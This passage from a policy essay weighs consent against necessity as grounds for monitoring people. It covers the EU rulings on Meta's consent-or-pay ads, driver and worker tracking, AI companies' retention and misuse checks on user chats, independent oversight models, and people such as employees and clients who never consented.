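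The advertising industry objected to the EDPB's reading of the law, which Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) called "expansive and unprecedented." The paper also complained that the EDPB had consulted nobody affected. Alliance Digitale represents companies that depend on advertising revenue, but its complaint about the lack of consultation may still be fair.

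The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) then became more important than the GDPR. It applies to a few very large companies, called gatekeepers. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Digital Markets Act* that gatekeepers need consent of the GDPR standard to combine personal data across their services, and cannot rely on legitimate interests or a contract instead. They must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service.

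In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the two-option model (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). Meta had already added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024. The Commission acknowledged Meta's promise to present this choice more clearly from January 2026, and said it would then gather evidence on how many people took it up (European Commission, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025).

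By March 2026 the two sides were still far apart. Meta (2026) said that it had appealed against the fine and that its free option went "far above and beyond" the law. Consumer groups disagreed. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) makes three main complaints about the new screens:

- Users first choose between paying and seeing ads, and only those who choose ads learn that a less personalised version exists.
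- People who pick that version have to sit through ad breaks. The DMA allows a worse service only where the missing data directly causes it, and BEUC argues that missing data doesn't require an interruption.
- Many users will probably find personalised ads already selected. The new screens carry over earlier settings, and an earlier version told people they were "all set" before they reached this choice.

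Meta might answer that it has to show less personalised ads differently because they earn less. The ad breaks would then be a consequence of lost revenue, and it isn't obvious that the law's exception covers that. BEUC and Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), whose signatories include the privacy group noyb, call on the Commission to impose recurring penalties. These can reach 5 percent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover, according to Rijo.

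Little of this binds AI companies directly. The EDPB limited its opinion to behavioural advertising on large platforms, and the seven gatekeepers that Rijo names include Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that draft EU guidelines would require gatekeepers to get separate consent before combining people's data across services to train AI.

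Meta's third option would also make no sense for safety monitoring. Someone who turns down personalised ads harms nobody, so a company can let her opt out, with or without a fee. But people planning attacks would buy exemptions from misuse checks if an AI company sold them for $10 a month.

### Applying the tests to five groups

The table applies these tests to the groups discussed so far. The compute row covers identity checks on companies. The GDPR protects only people, but we can still ask whether a company was free to refuse.

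| Group | What they usually know | What refusing costs | Can they change their minds? | Does agreeing count as consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers offered a discount | What the insurer records, but seldom how it affects the price | The discount | Yes, though quitting late can bring a surcharge | Mostly, while untracked cover stays affordable |
| Workers | Anything from full details to nothing | Possibly the job | Rarely, without leaving | Usually not |
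| Compute customers | What the provider asks for | Large-scale computing power | They can stop buying, but the provider keeps its records | Yes, if providers set different terms; no, if the law imposes the checks on all of them |
| Large AI customers | The full terms, which their lawyers have read | The strongest models, unless they negotiate | Yes, by changing the storage arrangement or the provider | Yes for the company, but not for its staff |
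| Individual AI users | Often not that people may read their chats | The service, when rivals have similar terms | They can leave, but can't take back data already used for training | Weakly for safety checks, and hardly at all for reuse they don't know about |

Drivers' agreement to be monitored comes closest to consent, but one detail in their contracts would trouble a European regulator. At the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied, anyone who quit after the two-month grace period got the maximum surcharge. The insurer did this because bad drivers would otherwise leave just before their scores counted, but a penalty for withdrawing is the kind of detriment that Recital 42 refers to.

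Individual AI users are the hardest group to judge. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can easily do without it, but someone who relies on it to run a small business and has months of saved preferences would find it harder to leave, as would a Facebook user whose friends are all on the site. Open-weight models are a real alternative for people with the right skills and hardware, but they are not much help to people with little technical knowledge.

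Reuse of chats for training is easier to assess. A study that King and Saade co-authored found that six major US developers all train on customers' chats by default, and at least two major chatbots offer no way to opt out. Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent, so a company that trains by default in Europe needs a legal basis other than consent.

Age and distress also matter more for this group than for the others. The EDPB says children should not face a consent-or-pay choice at all. An AI company that accepts teenagers can hardly cite their agreement to explain why its staff read a conversation about self-harm, though the child's safety might be an excellent reason to read it.

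### What customers who could refuse asked for

Large customers who refused Anthropic's 30-day retention rule won a promise of a different design in twelve weeks, but people on consumer plans got no such option.

This is a reason to doubt that consumers' acceptance of a term shows they find it tolerable. A bank that could refuse a term probably finds it tolerable if it accepts. But a person with no lawyer and no comparable alternative may accept because the term is tolerable to her or because she has no practical way to reject it, and we can't tell which from her click.

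Consumers might have accepted retention even with a bank's bargaining power, because most individuals risk only their own secrets, while the banks had their clients' data to protect. But consumers' continued use of chatbots doesn't show that they would have, so anyone who wants to rely on their consent needs other evidence.

The terms that large customers accepted may be more informative than those they rejected. They accepted monitoring but insisted on controlling the stored data and who could read it. If well-advised customers accept automated checks, an AI company has some basis for thinking that these checks are reasonable for others too, but much less for thinking the same about human reviewers reading the conversations.

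Consumers can't simply adopt the banks' arrangement, because a bank's security team investigates the bank's employees, while a consumer who received the alerts about her own account would be investigating herself. She would need a third party, such as an independent reviewer who opens flagged conversations and tells the company only which accounts to suspend, or a consumer organisation that negotiates the terms for all users. Either would cost money, and a company that expects few customers to leave has little reason to pay for it.

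### Oversight that doesn't rest on consent

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital's computers. The attack would endanger patients, who have not agreed to bear that risk. It would be odd if his refusal to be monitored decided whether anyone may check his conversations.

The main argument against basing AI oversight on consent is that a person who consents gives up a claim of her own, whereas monitoring for misuse mainly protects other people. Consent-based monitoring would also be ineffective if users could withdraw their consent without detriment, as European law requires, because an attacker could opt out when he started planning.

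Societies already monitor people without their consent in order to protect others. Police can stop a driver for a breath test, and inspectors can enter a restaurant kitchen. Such monitoring is justified when the law permits it, it meets a need that no gentler measure would, its benefit is in proportion to the intrusion, and somebody independent checks that the powers aren't abused.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied such standards to bulk interception of communications, which is much more intrusive than a breath test. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk without suspecting anyone in particular. But an independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and there must be supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards. The court found that the British system had fallen short,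 partly because a government minister had approved the warrants.

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) sketches similar limits for a US law on AI. Automated systems would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would have to delete stored data after a set time. The police could not use the data for other purposes. Independent boards would check for "scope creep", and people could sue over misuse of their data.

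De Mello Barreto's model is the Bank Secrecy Act. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government could not get banks' records without legal process and because the rules targeted particular transactions. He warns that courts may demand more for AI, because conversations reveal intimate thoughts in a way that bank transfers don't.

OpenAI and Anthropic have built systems that look for patterns in records the customer holds, which makes it harder for them to argue that they must hold those records themselves for every business customer. Under a necessity test, Anthropic could still defend its default, but it would have to show someone outside the company that the newer design misses attacks or that some customers can't be trusted with the evidence.

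The obvious objection is that this view lets private companies watch people without permission. Police officers answer to courts and, indirectly, to voters, but an AI company answers mainly to its owners and would judge for itself how dangerous its users are and how much it needs to see. It could also stretch the word "safety" to justify keeping data that happens to be useful for training, and users would no longer have even a formal right to refuse.

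US law already lets companies do much of this monitoring. It restricts access to people's communications, but de Mello Barreto notes that it makes exceptions for a provider's ordinary business and for protecting the provider's rights and property. Companies also claim consent through their privacy policies, although lawyers often question whether that is enough. A user's click therefore restrains the company very little, but it lets the company answer complaints by pointing to the user's agreement instead of having to defend the monitoring.

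Under this view, a company would still have to ask before using conversations for training, advertising or product improvement, because those uses don't protect a hospital from attack. It would also have to tell people about the safety monitoring, even though they couldn't refuse it. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, telling people about a use of chat data made it seem more appropriate, by almost as much as asking their permission did.

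But this reply depends on laws that mostly don't exist. King and Saade describe US chatbot developers as facing "little to no oversight" of how they handle personal data. Europe is closer to having such laws. A company there that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh them against users' rights, users can object, and regulators can investigate. But no independent body routinely checks which conversations an AI company flags or how often it is wrong. Until one does, the objection stands, because companies are asking people to take their word for what is necessary.

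A law that required companies only to report the dangers they found might lead some to stop looking, as de Mello Barreto points out. They could also switch to designs that make looking impossible.

### People who never had the choice

Some people are never asked for their consent. King and Saade describe a database of more than 4 million face images that researchers built partly from old family photos on Flickr. Companies used it to train facial recognition. Reporters traced some of the photos to parents who hadn't known about the database. By then, some of the children pictured were teenagers, and several were frustrated that nobody had asked them.

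When an employer accepts an AI company's terms, they also apply to its staff. The employer can agree to what happens to its own secrets, but it can't consent on behalf of an employee who asks the workplace chatbot how to word a request for sick leave. Her own consent would count for little if she needs the tool to do her job. In Europe, the employer needs a legal basis other than consent and has to tell her what it records.

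The design that large customers won in 2026 may even leave her worse off. Under Anthropic's original rule, her conversation, if flagged, could have gone to a reviewer who had never heard of her. With customer-held logs, the alert goes to her employer's security team, who may know her manager. The bank that refused to let outsiders read its data was protecting its clients and itself, and its employees' interests were not necessarily the same.

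Staff can sometimes bargain as a group instead. The GDPR allows collective agreements to set rules for employees' data, and a German works council can block monitoring technology until the employer agrees terms with it or an arbitration panel decides. An agreement could limit who may open AI tool logs, and when. Bargaining may not make monitoring less stressful, judging by the survey of German industrial workers, but it puts employees closer to the position of Anthropic's large customers, who could refuse together.

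Collective bargaining doesn't protect people outside the company. A supplier whose email an agent reads, or a client whose file a lawyer pastes into a prompt, has no contract with the AI provider and no works council. For them, Nissenbaum's test is more useful than any form of consent. A client who gives her lawyer a document expects him to use it on her case, and might accept that security software will scan it. She would not expect it to help train a model, and her lawyer or his firm agreeing to that doesn't change what she expects.
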